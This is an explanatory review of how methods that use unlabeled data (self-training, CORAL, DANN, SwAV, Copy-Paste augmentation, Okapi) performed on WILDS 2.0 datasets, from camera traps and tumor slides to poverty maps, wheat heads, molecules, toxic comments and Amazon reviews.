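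#### Rare species and short training

Two further causes are plausible for the self-training methods, though nobody has tested either on this dataset. One is that pseudo-labels mostly repeat what the model has already learned. A teacher that classifies common species well and rare ones badly will produce many correct labels for the common species and few for the rare ones. Macro F1 weights all species equally, so more examples of common species add little to the score.

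The self-training methods may also have stopped training too early. In the main comparison, a method used each unlabeled photo about three times when there were three unlabeled photos for every labeled one, and about five times when there were fifteen. The fully labeled run needed twice as many passes to converge.

### When contrastive pretraining carries over to new domains

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) developed a theory in *Connect, Not Collapse* that could explain why SwAV helps on some datasets and not on others. The theory covers contrastive pretraining, which trains a model to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. Shen and colleagues count SwAV as a contrastive method.

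The theory asks how easily random cropping and recoloring can make two images look alike. Take clocks and butterflies, each as sketches and as photos, with labels only for the sketches. A small crop of a clock photo in gray may look much like a crop of a clock sketch. The more often this happens for two groups of images, the higher their connectivity. The theory uses three such quantities:

- Across-domain connectivity (α) is for the same class in different domains, such as clock photos and clock sketches.
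- Across-class connectivity (β) is for different classes in the same domain, such as clock photos and butterfly photos.
- Across-both connectivity (γ) is for different classes in different domains, such as clock photos and butterfly sketches.

Shen and colleagues prove that pretraining produces features that carry over to the new domain if two conditions hold. Both α and β must be greater than γ, and images of the same class and domain must be more strongly connected than any of these pairs. The proof assumes a simplified random model of the connections and enough images.

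#### Why the condition matters

The proof is easiest to follow with just four images. Let ρ be the connectivity of an image with altered versions of itself. Pretraining can then choose among four features, and it prefers those with the greatest strength:

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ |
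| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β |

Suppose the model has room for three features. The class feature is stronger than the mixed one by 2(α − γ), and the domain feature is stronger by 2(β − γ). If α and β are both greater than γ, the mixed feature is the weakest and the model leaves it out. A classifier trained on the sketches then has to rely on the class feature, which is also correct for the photos.

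If α is less than γ and β is greater than γ, the class feature drops out instead. The mixed feature separates the two sketches just as well, but its signs are reversed for the photos, so the classifier mislabels every photo.

When the condition holds, the model keeps the domain feature, so it can still tell sketches from photos. CORAL and DANN are designed to do the opposite. On DomainNet, a classifier that had to tell two domains apart had an error of 8% with SwAV's features and 14% with DANN's. Yet when both methods used strong augmentation, they were about equally accurate on the new domains, averaging 44.9% and 45.8%.

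#### The measurements for slides and camera traps

Qu and Xie applied this theory to two WILDS datasets. Following Shen and colleagues, they estimated connectivity by training a classifier to distinguish two groups of augmented images, for example zebras at one camera and lions at another. They used the classifier's error rate as the estimate, because groups that are easy to confuse are strongly connected. The last column shows out-of-distribution scores without and with SwAV pretraining.

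| Dataset | α | β | γ | α/γ | β/γ | Score without → with SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 65.2 → 91.4 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 1.53 | 0.93 | 30.4 → 31.2 |

Camelyon17 meets the condition, but iWildCam doesn't because iWildCam's β is smaller than its γ. Qu and Xie consider this consistent with the large gain on tumor slides and the small one on camera traps.

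The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On iWildCam, β and γ differ by only 0.005, and the estimates are averages over 15 pairs chosen at random from thousands. If the error rates of single pairs had a standard deviation of just 0.02, the standard error of the difference would be 0.007, which is larger than the difference.

The ratio that matters most also points the other way. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to SwAV's accuracy on 12 pairs of DomainNet domains:

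accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 · (β/γ)^2.7

The formula explained 78% of the variation after adjusting for the difficulty of each target. Its exponents give far more weight to α/γ, which is much higher on iWildCam than on Camelyon17. The formula can't predict scores on other datasets, but if its weights carried over, pretraining should have worked better on the camera traps. The four-image example also suggests that iWildCam's violation is the milder kind. When α is greater than γ and β is less than γ, the domain feature drops out and the classifier uses both the class feature and the mixed feature. It still classifies both photos correctly, but by a smaller margin than the sketches.

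The two SwAV scores aren't a fair comparison either. For Camelyon17, Qu and Xie used a network pretrained on the dataset's own unlabeled slides. For iWildCam, they used one pretrained on ImageNet, not on the unlabeled camera-trap photos. The increase from 30.4 to 31.2 therefore doesn't show what those photos can contribute. Of the results here, only SwAV's 29.0 in WILDS 2.0 does.

*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported very different values for iWildCam without augmentation: 0.007 for α, 0.008 for β and 0.021 for γ. By these figures, the dataset fails both parts of the condition. Some of the difference is expected, because groups of unaltered photos are easier to tell apart. Whether a dataset meets the condition therefore depends on the augmentation and the details of the measurement.

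Shen and colleagues have better evidence for the theory itself. They pretrained a network only on the images that looked most typical of their domain, which connect the domains least. This lowered accuracy in the new domain by 4 to 16 percentage points compared with pretraining on random subsets of equal size. Nobody has done this experiment with camera traps.

### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

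If the background misleads the model, one remedy is to change it. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, did this with an augmentation called Copy-Paste, which works on labeled photos only:

1. Take a labeled photo and cut out the animal with a mask that marks its outline.
2. List the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
3. Pick a random empty photo from one of these cameras.
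4. Paste the animal onto it and keep the original label.

The training set has 48,021 empty photos to draw on. The masks came from an earlier competition, whose organizers produced them automatically, using one program to find the animals and another to trace their outlines.

Step 2 is included because part of the background is useful. Even at new cameras, an elephant is more likely in a savanna and very unlikely in a Guatemalan forest. The exact position of two trees, by contrast, doesn't help identify animals at other cameras. Gao and colleagues call an augmentation targeted if it randomizes the misleading features that vary between domains and preserves the useful ones.

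Their results, in macro F1 at the test cameras, support the distinction:

| Training | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| Copy-Paste with backgrounds from all cameras | 34.7 | 0.5 |
| Copy-Paste with backgrounds from cameras that saw the species | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Copy-Paste with backgrounds from the same country | 36.7 | 0.7 |

Random backgrounds already help considerably, and keeping the habitat plausible adds almost 2 points. Choosing backgrounds by country works about as well as choosing them by species, which suggests the species rule preserves habitat. The best of the other methods in the comparison reached 33.3.

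Copy-Paste gained 6.3 points without any unlabeled photos. But it requires knowledge that the unlabeled-data methods don't use: the animal determines the label, and the habitat is a useful hint.

The habitat effect may also help explain CORAL's poor score. CORAL and DANN penalize features that differ between the labeled and unlabeled cameras. If the two sets contain different proportions of forest and savanna, both methods suppress features that represent habitat. But the two sets of cameras are supposed to be similar, and DANN lost almost nothing, so this is at most part of the explanation.

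#### The argument in a linear model

Gao and colleagues also derive the advantage mathematically for a simple linear model with unlimited data from each training domain. Randomizing every feature that varies between domains, including habitat, gives exactly the same expected error as a model that ignores all these features. Adding training domains doesn't bring that error any closer to the best possible model's.

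Without augmentation, the model may learn coincidences between backgrounds and labels. If the number p of features that vary between domains is greater than D, the expected extra error is at least

E · (1 − D/p)

With 243 cameras and 505 such features, for example, this is 52% of E. In this model, more photos from the same cameras don't help, because the coincidences remain. Flips and other generic changes don't help either. A targeted augmentation removes the misleading features, and with enough domains the extra error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D. Real image networks are not linear, but the result is consistent with the fully labeled run, which added thousands of cameras and hundreds of thousands of labels.

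### Copy-Paste after pretraining

Qu and Xie combined the two approaches in a procedure called Connect Later. It pretrains a network with generic augmentations such as cropping, then fine-tunes it on labeled data with a targeted augmentation. Pretraining is meant to produce good features within each domain, even if they don't match across domains, and the targeted augmentation is then meant to connect the domains.

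| | No pretraining | SwAV pretraining | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.4 ± 0.6 | 31.2 ± 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Copy-Paste | 36.1 ± 0.7 | 36.9 ± 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gain from Copy-Paste | 5.7 | 5.7 | |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Copy-Paste accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Pretraining adds 0.8 points with or without Copy-Paste, so this dataset gives no sign that the augmentation makes pretraining more useful. The 0.8 points that pretraining adds to Copy-Paste are only about 1.6 times their standard error, and Gao and colleagues had already reached 36.5 with Copy-Paste alone. The paper's results table gives 15 runs for every iWildCam method, but according to the appendix only Connect Later had 15, because of an outlier, and the others had 5.

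Since the pretraining used ImageNet, the 36.9 is not evidence that unlabeled camera-trap photos help. Running SwAV on the 819,120 photos and then fine-tuning with Copy-Paste would test whether they do.

### Augmentation without masks and larger models

Copy-Paste needs an outline of every animal, which most datasets don't have. Wang and colleagues proposed a more general augmentation, Frequency-Pixel Connect, that mixes two whole images. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude of each wave reflects mainly the style of the image, such as its lighting, and the phase reflects mainly the shapes. The procedure has three steps:

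1. Mix the amplitudes of the two images but keep the phase of the first, which changes its style and preserves its shapes.
2. Separately, blend the pixels of the two images.
3. Combine the two results into one image, which keeps the label of the first.

On iWildCam, Wang and colleagues report scoring 3.0 points higher than earlier generic methods, and also higher than augmentations designed for the dataset. Their summary says the method mixes a labeled image with one from the target domain, which would be a new use for unlabeled photos. But in their detailed description, the method mixes two images from the source domains, so it's unclear whether unlabeled photos contributed to the gain.

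Their augmentation raised α to 0.212, about four times γ (0.051), while β stayed below γ at 0.030. Scores improved even though iWildCam still failed the part of the condition that Qu and Xie had blamed, which requires β to exceed γ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers augmentations used in pretraining, because this augmentation was used in fine-tuning. But it suggests that a low β is not what limits models' performance on camera traps.

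A stronger starting model helps more than any of these augmentations. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network trained on images and text from the internet, on the labeled photos and reached 43.5, or 45.5 with Copy-Paste. The 43.5 almost equals the 44.0 of the fully labeled run, which used a smaller network and 710,668 additional labels. CLIP's advantage comes from its pretraining and not just its size. When Qu and Xie trained the same architecture from random weights, it scored only 7.8, compared with 42.8 starting from CLIP's weights.

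## Poverty maps, wheat heads and molecules: methods outside image classification

On PovertyMap, GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA, no method that used unlabeled data scored higher than standard training. In the three image datasets discussed so far, the model assigns one class to each image, which is the kind of task the self-training methods were designed for. In PovertyMap it predicts a number, in GlobalWheat a set of boxes, and in OGB-MolPCBA 128 separate yes-or-no answers about a molecule.

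Some parts of the methods don't work outside image classification. Poverty mapping has no classes, so pseudo-labels can't take their usual form and FixMatch can't use its confidence threshold. The wheat and molecule experiments used no data augmentation, so FixMatch and SwAV could not run, and Noisy Student kept only part of its noise. No run on these three datasets used correct labels for all the extra examples, so it is unknown how much those labels would have helped.

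### Poverty maps: predicting a number

A model trained in countries with household surveys could help direct aid in countries without them. In the first of PovertyMap's five versions, the model trains on 9,797 labeled images from 13 countries. The methods also get 55,275 unlabeled images of areas near survey sites in the five test countries.

The score is a correlation, which is 1 if predicted wealth rises exactly in line with surveyed wealth and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Because cities are usually richer than villages, a model that only tells them apart could reach a moderate correlation overall. The official score is the lower of the correlations within urban and within rural areas, so telling the two apart is not enough to score well.

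The table shows these scores, with the standard deviation over the five versions in parentheses. The last column treats the five versions as independent runs, which probably overstates the uncertainty because some sets of countries are harder than others for every method.

| Method | Training countries | New countries | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
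| Standard training, no augmentation | 0.65 | 0.50 (0.07) | +0.01 | 0.2 |
| Standard training (baseline) | 0.66 | 0.49 (0.06) | – | – |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.36 (0.08) | −0.13 | 2.9 |
| DANN | 0.50 | 0.33 (0.10) | −0.16 | 3.1 |
| FixMatch | 0.54 | 0.30 (0.11) | −0.19 | 3.4 |
| Noisy Student | 0.61 | 0.42 (0.11) | −0.07 | 1.2 |
| SwAV | 0.60 | 0.45 (0.05) | −0.04 | 1.1 |

CORAL, DANN and FixMatch did clearly worse than the baseline. CORAL and DANN made wealth predictions worse by about as much in the training countries as in the new ones.

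CORAL and DANN don't need classes, so both work unchanged for regression. But a version of label-proportion shift may affect them. If the new countries are poorer than the training countries, features that track wealth will differ between the two sets of images, and the penalty will weaken those features. That would lower the correlation score, even in the training countries. A constant error would not, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. This explanation fits the results, but Sagawa and colleagues did not test it.

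#### Why a number makes a poor pseudo-label

A hard pseudo-label contains more certainty than the prediction it comes from. If a classifier gives "antelope" a probability of 0.92, the pseudo-label is simply "antelope", and training raises the probability toward 1. A predicted number has no such rounding step. If the model predicts a wealth index of 0.3, the pseudo-label is 0.3, and the squared error between them is

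(0.3 − 0.3)² = 0

Pseudo-Label takes the label and the prediction from the same augmented image, so on this task its unlabeled loss would always be zero. The gradient would also be zero and the model would learn nothing from the image, so Sagawa and colleagues left the method out.

FixMatch still has a training signal because it compares two versions of an image. *Okapi* (Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues, 2022) describes the variant used for PovertyMap, which minimizes the squared error between the predictions for the weakly and strongly augmented versions of every image. If the model predicts 0.3 for the weakly augmented version and 0.1 for the strongly augmented one, the loss is 0.04.

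Without a confidence threshold, FixMatch trains on all of the model's predictions, accurate or not. Even the nearly random predictions from early in training get full weight in the loss, whereas the original threshold would have excluded most of them.

Adapting Noisy Student to regression removes less of the method than adapting FixMatch does, because Noisy Student has no confidence threshold to lose and its labels come from a teacher that has finished training. Sagawa and colleagues give its formula only for classes, but the obvious adaptation is to use the teacher's predicted number as the student's target. The student can still learn from these targets because it trains with dropout and strong augmentation. This may be why Noisy Student scored 0.42 and FixMatch only 0.30, although the two also differ in other ways.

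To replace the missing confidence, one could train several models and keep only the images on which they agree, or divide the wealth index into bands and treat the bands as classes. Bands would make hard pseudo-labels and confidence thresholds usable again, but they would discard differences in wealth within a band, which the correlation measures.

#### What SwAV's result adds

SwAV had the smallest deficit of the five methods, but its failure to help is the most informative. The lack of classes can't explain it, because SwAV doesn't predict wealth during pretraining and then fine-tunes on the labels exactly as standard training does. The use of satellite images can't explain it either, because SwAV improved the land-use model, which also uses them. Pretraining should also have had more to add here, because the poverty model, like the tumor model, apparently started from random weights.

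Sagawa and colleagues write that every method underperformed standard training on this dataset, but in their results table they mark SwAV's 0.45 as within the error range of the best score. How much worse SwAV did is therefore uncertain, and the evidence is stronger for SwAV not helping than for it doing harm.

The augmentations are one possible cause. Poverty images include infrared channels, but SwAV's random recoloring changed only red, green and blue. Two crops of the same place therefore kept matching infrared values, and the network may have learned to pair them by soil or vegetation instead of by buildings and roads. Augmentation also brought no benefit in standard training, and Bartlett and colleagues found that it lowered performance. Some augmentations may not preserve the label. For example, blanking out a square of the image can hide the only built-up part of a village.

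Another possible cause is that the pretraining task has too little to do with wealth. In earlier work on poverty mapping, researchers pretrained networks to predict how bright a place is at night, which is closely related to its level of development. Sagawa and colleagues point out that those studies tested models on new places in the same countries they were trained on, so they don't show whether pretraining on night lights would help in new countries.

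#### The same method with other settings

Bartlett and colleagues repeated the PovertyMap experiments with their own training setup. They used the ResNet network of WILDS 2.0 and also ConvNeXt, a newer network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared standard training and FixMatch with their own method, Okapi, which doesn't need classes or augmentation:

1. Compute the features of labeled and unlabeled images.
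2. Train a small classifier to estimate how likely each image is to come from the labeled set.
3. Pair each image with its nearest neighbors in the other set, but leave out images that the classifier places in one set with near certainty, and pairs whose estimates differ too much.
4. Train the model to give paired images similar features.

A village in one country is paired with a similar-looking village in another instead of with a second augmented version. Step 3 addresses a weakness of CORAL and DANN, which try to match all of one set to all of the other even if some images have no counterpart.

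The table gives the correlations in new countries.

| Method | WILDS 2.0, ResNet | Bartlett and colleagues, ResNet | Bartlett and colleagues, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| FixMatch | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Okapi | – | 0.52 | 0.55 |

FixMatch matched standard training when Bartlett and colleagues ran it on the ResNet, so its large loss in WILDS 2.0 was not inevitable for a regression task. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.53, an increase of almost four times the standard error of the difference. Several things changed at once, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the source of the unlabeled images, which came from the validation countries instead of the test countries. The experiments don't show which change mattered.

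FixMatch failed again with ConvNeXt, with a mean squared error of 0.88, compared with 0.35 for standard training. Its error also varied widely between the five versions of the dataset. On camera traps, FixMatch was worse than standard training with the ResNet but better with ConvNeXt. One run of FixMatch with one network is therefore weak evidence of how well the method suits a task.

The evidence for Okapi's advantage on poverty maps is thin, although Bartlett and colleagues describe the method's advantage as convincing. With ConvNeXt, Okapi beats standard training by 0.02, about a third of the standard error, and with the ResNet it was 0.01 behind. Leaving out the filters in step 3 only lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.54. Okapi shows that a method can use unlabeled images for regression without harming the predictions, but not yet that the images improve them.

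### Wheat heads: labels that move with the image

In each field photo, the wheat model must draw a box around every wheat head, the part of the plant that holds the grain. Plant scientists use these boxes to estimate the number, size and health of the heads. The labeled training set has only 2,943 photos because crowded, overlapping heads are hard to label. The test photos contain about 47 heads on average, with averages for individual photo sessions ranging from 2 to 123.

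The label for each wheat head is a box, stored as a set of coordinates. Suppose a photo is 1,024 pixels wide and a head lies between 400 and 460 pixels from the left edge. Shifting the photo 50 pixels to the right moves the head to between 450 and 510, and flipping the original photo horizontally moves it to between 564 and 624. Cropping may cut the head in half or remove it. In each of these cases the original box is wrong, whereas a photo of an antelope still shows an antelope after a shift or a flip.

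Sagawa and colleagues say they left out augmentation here for simplicity. The obstacle was the available implementation more than the task, because a program can move the bounding boxes along with the image, and changes in brightness or color don't move them.

The table compares standard training with the two methods that ran on this dataset. Its last column gives results for ten replicates, then for three.

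| Method | Training sessions | New sessions | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error (10 / 3 replicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8 (0.1) | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – |
| Pseudo-Label | 75.2 (1.2) | 42.7 (4.8) | −7.8 | 4.8 / 2.7 |
| Noisy Student | 78.8 (0.5) | 49.3 (3.7) | −1.2 | 0.9 / 0.5 |

Pseudo-Label probably does perform worse than the baseline. Noisy Student's shortfall is well within the range of chance, and the paper's results table marks it that way, although the text counts Noisy Student among the methods that underperformed. On their ICLR slide, Sagawa and colleagues describe the overall results more accurately, writing that many methods perform similarly to standard training or even underperform it. In the training sessions, Noisy Student scored one point higher than the baseline.

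#### Missing heads and missing fields

Pseudo-labels can cause a problem in detection that they don't cause in classification. When a classifier has low confidence in its label for a photo, Pseudo-Label can leave the photo out. A detector, however, may have high confidence in some of the wheat heads in a photo and low confidence in others. If the method keeps only the confident boxes and treats them as the complete label, every head without a box counts as background. If a photo has 47 heads and the model confidently finds 38, it would learn that the other nine are not wheat, and could then find fewer heads in the next photo. Sagawa and colleagues don't describe how they handled uncertain boxes, so it's unclear whether this contributed to Pseudo-Label's loss.

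The unlabeled photos also covered only nine of the 21 target sessions, while the score averages all 21. If a method gained 3 points in those nine sessions and nothing elsewhere, its score would rise by only 1.3 points. The standard error of Noisy Student's difference from the baseline is 1.3 points with ten replicates and 2.4 with three, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. The rest of the unlabeled data would only partly solve this. WILDS 2.0 has another 42,445 photos from 53 extra sessions, including two in Canada, but none from Australia, where 11 of the 21 target sessions took place.

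### Molecules: no harmless changes

OGB-MolPCBA represents each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as lines. The model predicts whether the molecule is active in each of 128 laboratory tests, called assays. Assays are expensive, so most molecules in the public database PubChem have no results, and even labeled molecules have results for only some of the 128. The training set has 350,343 labeled molecules, and the methods also used 517,048 unlabeled ones.

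The table gives average precision in percent. Sagawa and colleagues report no in-distribution scores because the dataset has no separate test set for them.

| Method | New scaffolds | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.3 (0.1) | – |
| CORAL | 26.6 (0.2) | −1.7 |
| DANN | 20.4 (0.8) | −7.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 19.7 (0.1) | −8.6 |
| Noisy Student | 27.5 (0.1) | −0.8 |

Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, so none of these losses is likely to be due to chance. Even Noisy Student's loss of 0.8 points, measured over three replicates, is about ten times its standard error.

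The lack of augmentation is a more fundamental problem for molecules than for wheat. Removing a small part of a photo rarely changes what it shows, but removing one carbon and two hydrogen atoms from ethanol gives methanol, which is far more poisonous. Some changes are harmless, such as listing the atoms in a different order, but a graph network gives the same result for any order, so it learns nothing from them.

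#### Rare activity and the timing of pseudo-labels

In most assays, few molecules are active, which may make hard pseudo-labels harmful. Suppose a model gives one molecule a 20% chance of being active and most others 1%. The first molecule is a promising candidate, and a high average precision depends on ranking such molecules near the top. But every molecule is more likely to be inactive than active, so they all get the pseudo-label "inactive". The model is 80% confident in that label for the first molecule, which is enough to pass a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. Training then pushes its 20% toward zero, removing the information that ranked it above the others.

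Noisy Student should have the same problem, since it also uses hard pseudo-labels and has no threshold. Yet it lost only 0.8 points, so rare activity alone cannot explain Pseudo-Label's loss of 8.6. Soft pseudo-labels would keep the 20%, and the WILDS software documentation lists them as an option for Noisy Student, so one could measure their effect.

Noisy Student scored 6.6 points higher than Pseudo-Label on wheat and 7.8 points higher on molecules, although neither method altered the inputs. Augmentation therefore can't be the only reason Noisy Student does better than methods that update their pseudo-labels in every batch. It could have made the difference on the tumor and land-use images, where Pseudo-Label took its labels from heavily altered images and Noisy Student from lightly altered ones. The wheat and molecule results make the timing of the labels a more plausible cause, but Noisy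 Student's dropout or Pseudo-Label's threshold could also explain the gap.

#### Which molecules chemists choose to test

The labeled and unlabeled molecules both come from the PubChem database, but chemists don't choose molecules for an assay at random. They may prefer those that are easy to buy or that resemble known drugs. Sagawa and colleagues drew their 5 million unlabeled molecules at random and warn that the two sets may differ in undocumented ways.

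Such a difference would affect all four methods. Pseudo-labels would be less accurate for kinds of molecules that chemists rarely test. CORAL and DANN would weaken the features that distinguish tested from untested molecules. Those features also help predict activity if chemists tend to test molecules they expect to be active.

The unlabeled "target" molecules are also only loosely tied to the test set. The benchmark groups labeled molecules by scaffold, their basic structure, and puts the rarest scaffolds in the test set. For the unlabeled molecules, Sagawa and colleagues used a substitute. They described every molecule by a list of small structural features and compared each unlabeled molecule with all the labeled ones:

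similarity = number of shared features / number of features found in either molecule

For example, if two molecules have 40 and 50 features and share 30 of them, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. WILDS 2.0 then assigned each unlabeled molecule to the scaffold group of the most similar labeled molecule. The description mentions no minimum similarity, so a molecule unlike any labeled one would still have been assigned to a group.

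The test set also has as many scaffold groups as labeled molecules, 43,793, so each test molecule is the only labeled one in its group. A model can learn a new hospital's consistent staining style from thousands of patches. The new scaffolds have only about 12 unlabeled molecules each on average, and they may have little in common besides being rare, but CORAL and DANN treat them all as a single target.

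The experiments also did not test self-supervised pretraining on either the wheat or the molecule dataset. The omission is notable for molecules because earlier researchers had already pretrained graph networks on unlabeled molecules. A task such as predicting a hidden atom from its neighbors, much like filling in a missing word, also would not require augmentations that preserve a molecule's activity. Sagawa and colleagues name self-supervised learning for graphs as a direction for future work.

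## Online comments and product reviews: little to gain even with labels

None of the methods clearly improved results on CivilComments or Amazon, the two text datasets. This is weaker evidence against the methods than their failures on camera traps and satellite images, because true labels hardly helped either. When Sagawa and colleagues restored the hidden labels of the added text, the official scores rose by only 2.8 percentage points on CivilComments and 2.2 on Amazon, compared with 23.9 on the satellite images.

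### Groups that the model has already seen

In CivilComments, a model labels comments on online articles as toxic or non-toxic. The training and test comments come from the same distribution, whereas a tumor detector that moves to a new hospital has to handle slides unlike any in its training data. The task is difficult because the score is the accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Black people. This is called a subpopulation shift because every group in the test set also occurs in training, but the score depends entirely on one group that may be rare in the training data.

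Unlabeled data add less information here than they do for a new hospital. Less than 4% of the comments in the CivilComments training data mention Black people, but that is still roughly 10,000 comments, so more unlabeled comments add few words or topics that aren't already in the training data. The model's errors come mostly from what it has learned about the groups, which depends on labels.

Amazon combines both kinds of shift, because the test reviewers are new and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In WILDS 1.0, Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 74.7% and a 10th-percentile accuracy of 57.3% for reviewers who also appear in the training data. For new reviewers, the figures were 71.9% and 53.8%. Moving to new reviewers therefore lowers 10th-percentile accuracy by 3.5 points, while the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy is more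 than 17 points in both cases.

### Toxic comments

The table gives accuracies on CivilComments in percent, with the standard deviation across replicates in parentheses. The last column assumes five replicates, the number used for this dataset in WILDS 1.0.

| Method | All comments | Worst group | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (baseline) | 89.8 | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – |
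| Pseudo-Label | 90.3 | 66.9 (2.6) | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masked language modeling | 89.4 | 65.7 (2.3) | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fully labeled run | 89.9 | 69.4 (0.6) | +2.8 | 3.7 |

Both methods are indistinguishable from the baseline. The fully labeled run used 1,551,515 additional labels, bringing its total to almost seven times the baseline's, but its accuracy on all comments was only 0.1 points higher.

Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training is much simpler and has a larger effect. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, so a model can reach high average accuracy while missing many of them. Koh and colleagues found that standard training classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in the worst group. Balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% without any new comments, while average accuracy fell to 89.8%. All the WILDS 2.0 runs in the table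 already include this balancing.

Later work also suggests that the main issue is the balance between the two classes. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrained only the last layer of a trained model and found that, on a version of CivilComments with four groups, balancing the classes worked nearly as well as balancing the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) attributes most of the imbalance among the 16 groups to the scarcity of toxic comments.

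#### Why more labels add so little

Listing the groups by identity shows a problem that balancing the classes does not fix. The accuracies below come from a model that Koh and colleagues trained to do equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments. The shares of toxic comments are calculated from their test-set counts, and the training data have similar proportions.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
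|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| White | 28% | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Male | 15% | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Female | 14% | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Christian | 9% | 92.6 | 69.2 |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model wrongly flags non-toxic comments about it. The word "Black" apparently makes the model more likely to predict that a comment is toxic, and the word "Christian" makes it less likely. In the test data, 1,537 comments that mention Black people are toxic and 3,335 are not, compared with 1,260 and 12,101 for comments that mention Christians. The odds of toxicity are therefore 4.4 times as high for comments that mention Black people. Balancing the toxic and non-toxic classes multiplies both odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change this ratio.

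Additional comments from the same distribution should have about the same ratio, even if they are labeled perfectly. They give the model more examples for learning other cues, but the identity remains a useful cue. Pseudo-labels have the same weakness and also repeat the model's existing mistakes. Adjusting the threshold for calling a comment toxic doesn't solve the problem either, because catching more toxic comments about Christians would mean flagging more harmless ones about Black people.

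Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Each comment's label is the majority vote of at least ten crowdworkers, and no model can reliably predict a label that would have been different with another group of raters. Crowdworkers may disagree more often about some identities than about others.

#### Why CORAL and DANN did not run

Sagawa and colleagues left out domain-invariant training because the labeled and unlabeled comments have the same distribution. About 92% of the unlabeled comments come from the same articles as the labeled ones. The unlabeled comments count as "extra" data in the benchmark only because nobody annotated which identities they mention.

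Because of class balancing, half of the labeled comments in each batch are toxic, while most of the unlabeled ones are not. CORAL and DANN penalize differences between labeled and unlabeled features, so they would have penalized the features the model needs for its task of detecting toxicity.

### Star ratings from the least predictable reviewers

The Amazon model predicts a rating from one to five stars. It trains on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and is tested on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. The unlabeled data are another 268,761 reviews by the test reviewers, about 200 each. The last column assumes three replicates.

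| Method | All reviews | 10th-percentile reviewer | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (baseline) | 72.0 | 54.2 (0.8) | – | – |
| CORAL | 71.7 | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| DANN | 71.7 | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 71.6 | 52.3 (1.1) | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| Masked language modeling | 71.9 | 53.9 (0.7) | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fully labeled run | 73.6 | 56.4 (0.8) | +2.2 | 3.4 |

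The official score is coarse because, with 75 reviews per person, a reviewer's accuracy can change only in steps of 1.33 points. A score of 53.3% means 40 correct predictions, and 54.7% means 41. CORAL and DANN evidently got 40 in every run, which explains their standard deviation of zero. The baseline's figures fit two runs with 41 and one with 40. The deficit of 0.9 points is therefore less than one review, and the ratio of 1.9 makes it look more certain than it is. Accuracy on all 100,050 test reviews is a finer measure, and by that measure CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label lost 0.3 to 0.4 points. These losses are small but probably real, because the standard deviations are only 0.1.

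Here too, there was little difference for CORAL and DANN to reduce. Reviewers were assigned to the splits at random, so the training reviewers as a group resemble the test reviewers. The important differences are between individual reviewers, on whom model accuracy in WILDS 1.0 ranged from 12% to 100%, but CORAL and DANN compare only the two groups. Pseudo-Label's labels are least reliable for the reviewers who determine the score. At 54% accuracy, almost half of the predictions for such a reviewer are wrong, although the confidence threshold removes some of them.

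#### What labels from the same people add

Sagawa and colleagues also did a fully labeled run with 2,927,841 reviews by 21,694 extra reviewers. This run had more than ten times as many added labels as the run with labels from the test reviewers, but it reached 54.7%, compared with 56.4% for the other. On all reviews, the two runs were closer, at 73.1% and 73.6%.

Personal rating habits could explain the difference. One five-star review in the dataset calls a pair of shoes decent and complains that the color fades very quickly. Another customer might write the same text and give three stars. Millions of other people's ratings don't show what a particular customer means by "decent", but 200 of that customer's own ratings might. The model doesn't receive the reviewer's identity, so it would have to infer it from writing style or choice of products. With labels from the test reviewers, the score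 also came close to the 57.3% that Koh and colleagues measured for reviewers in the training data.

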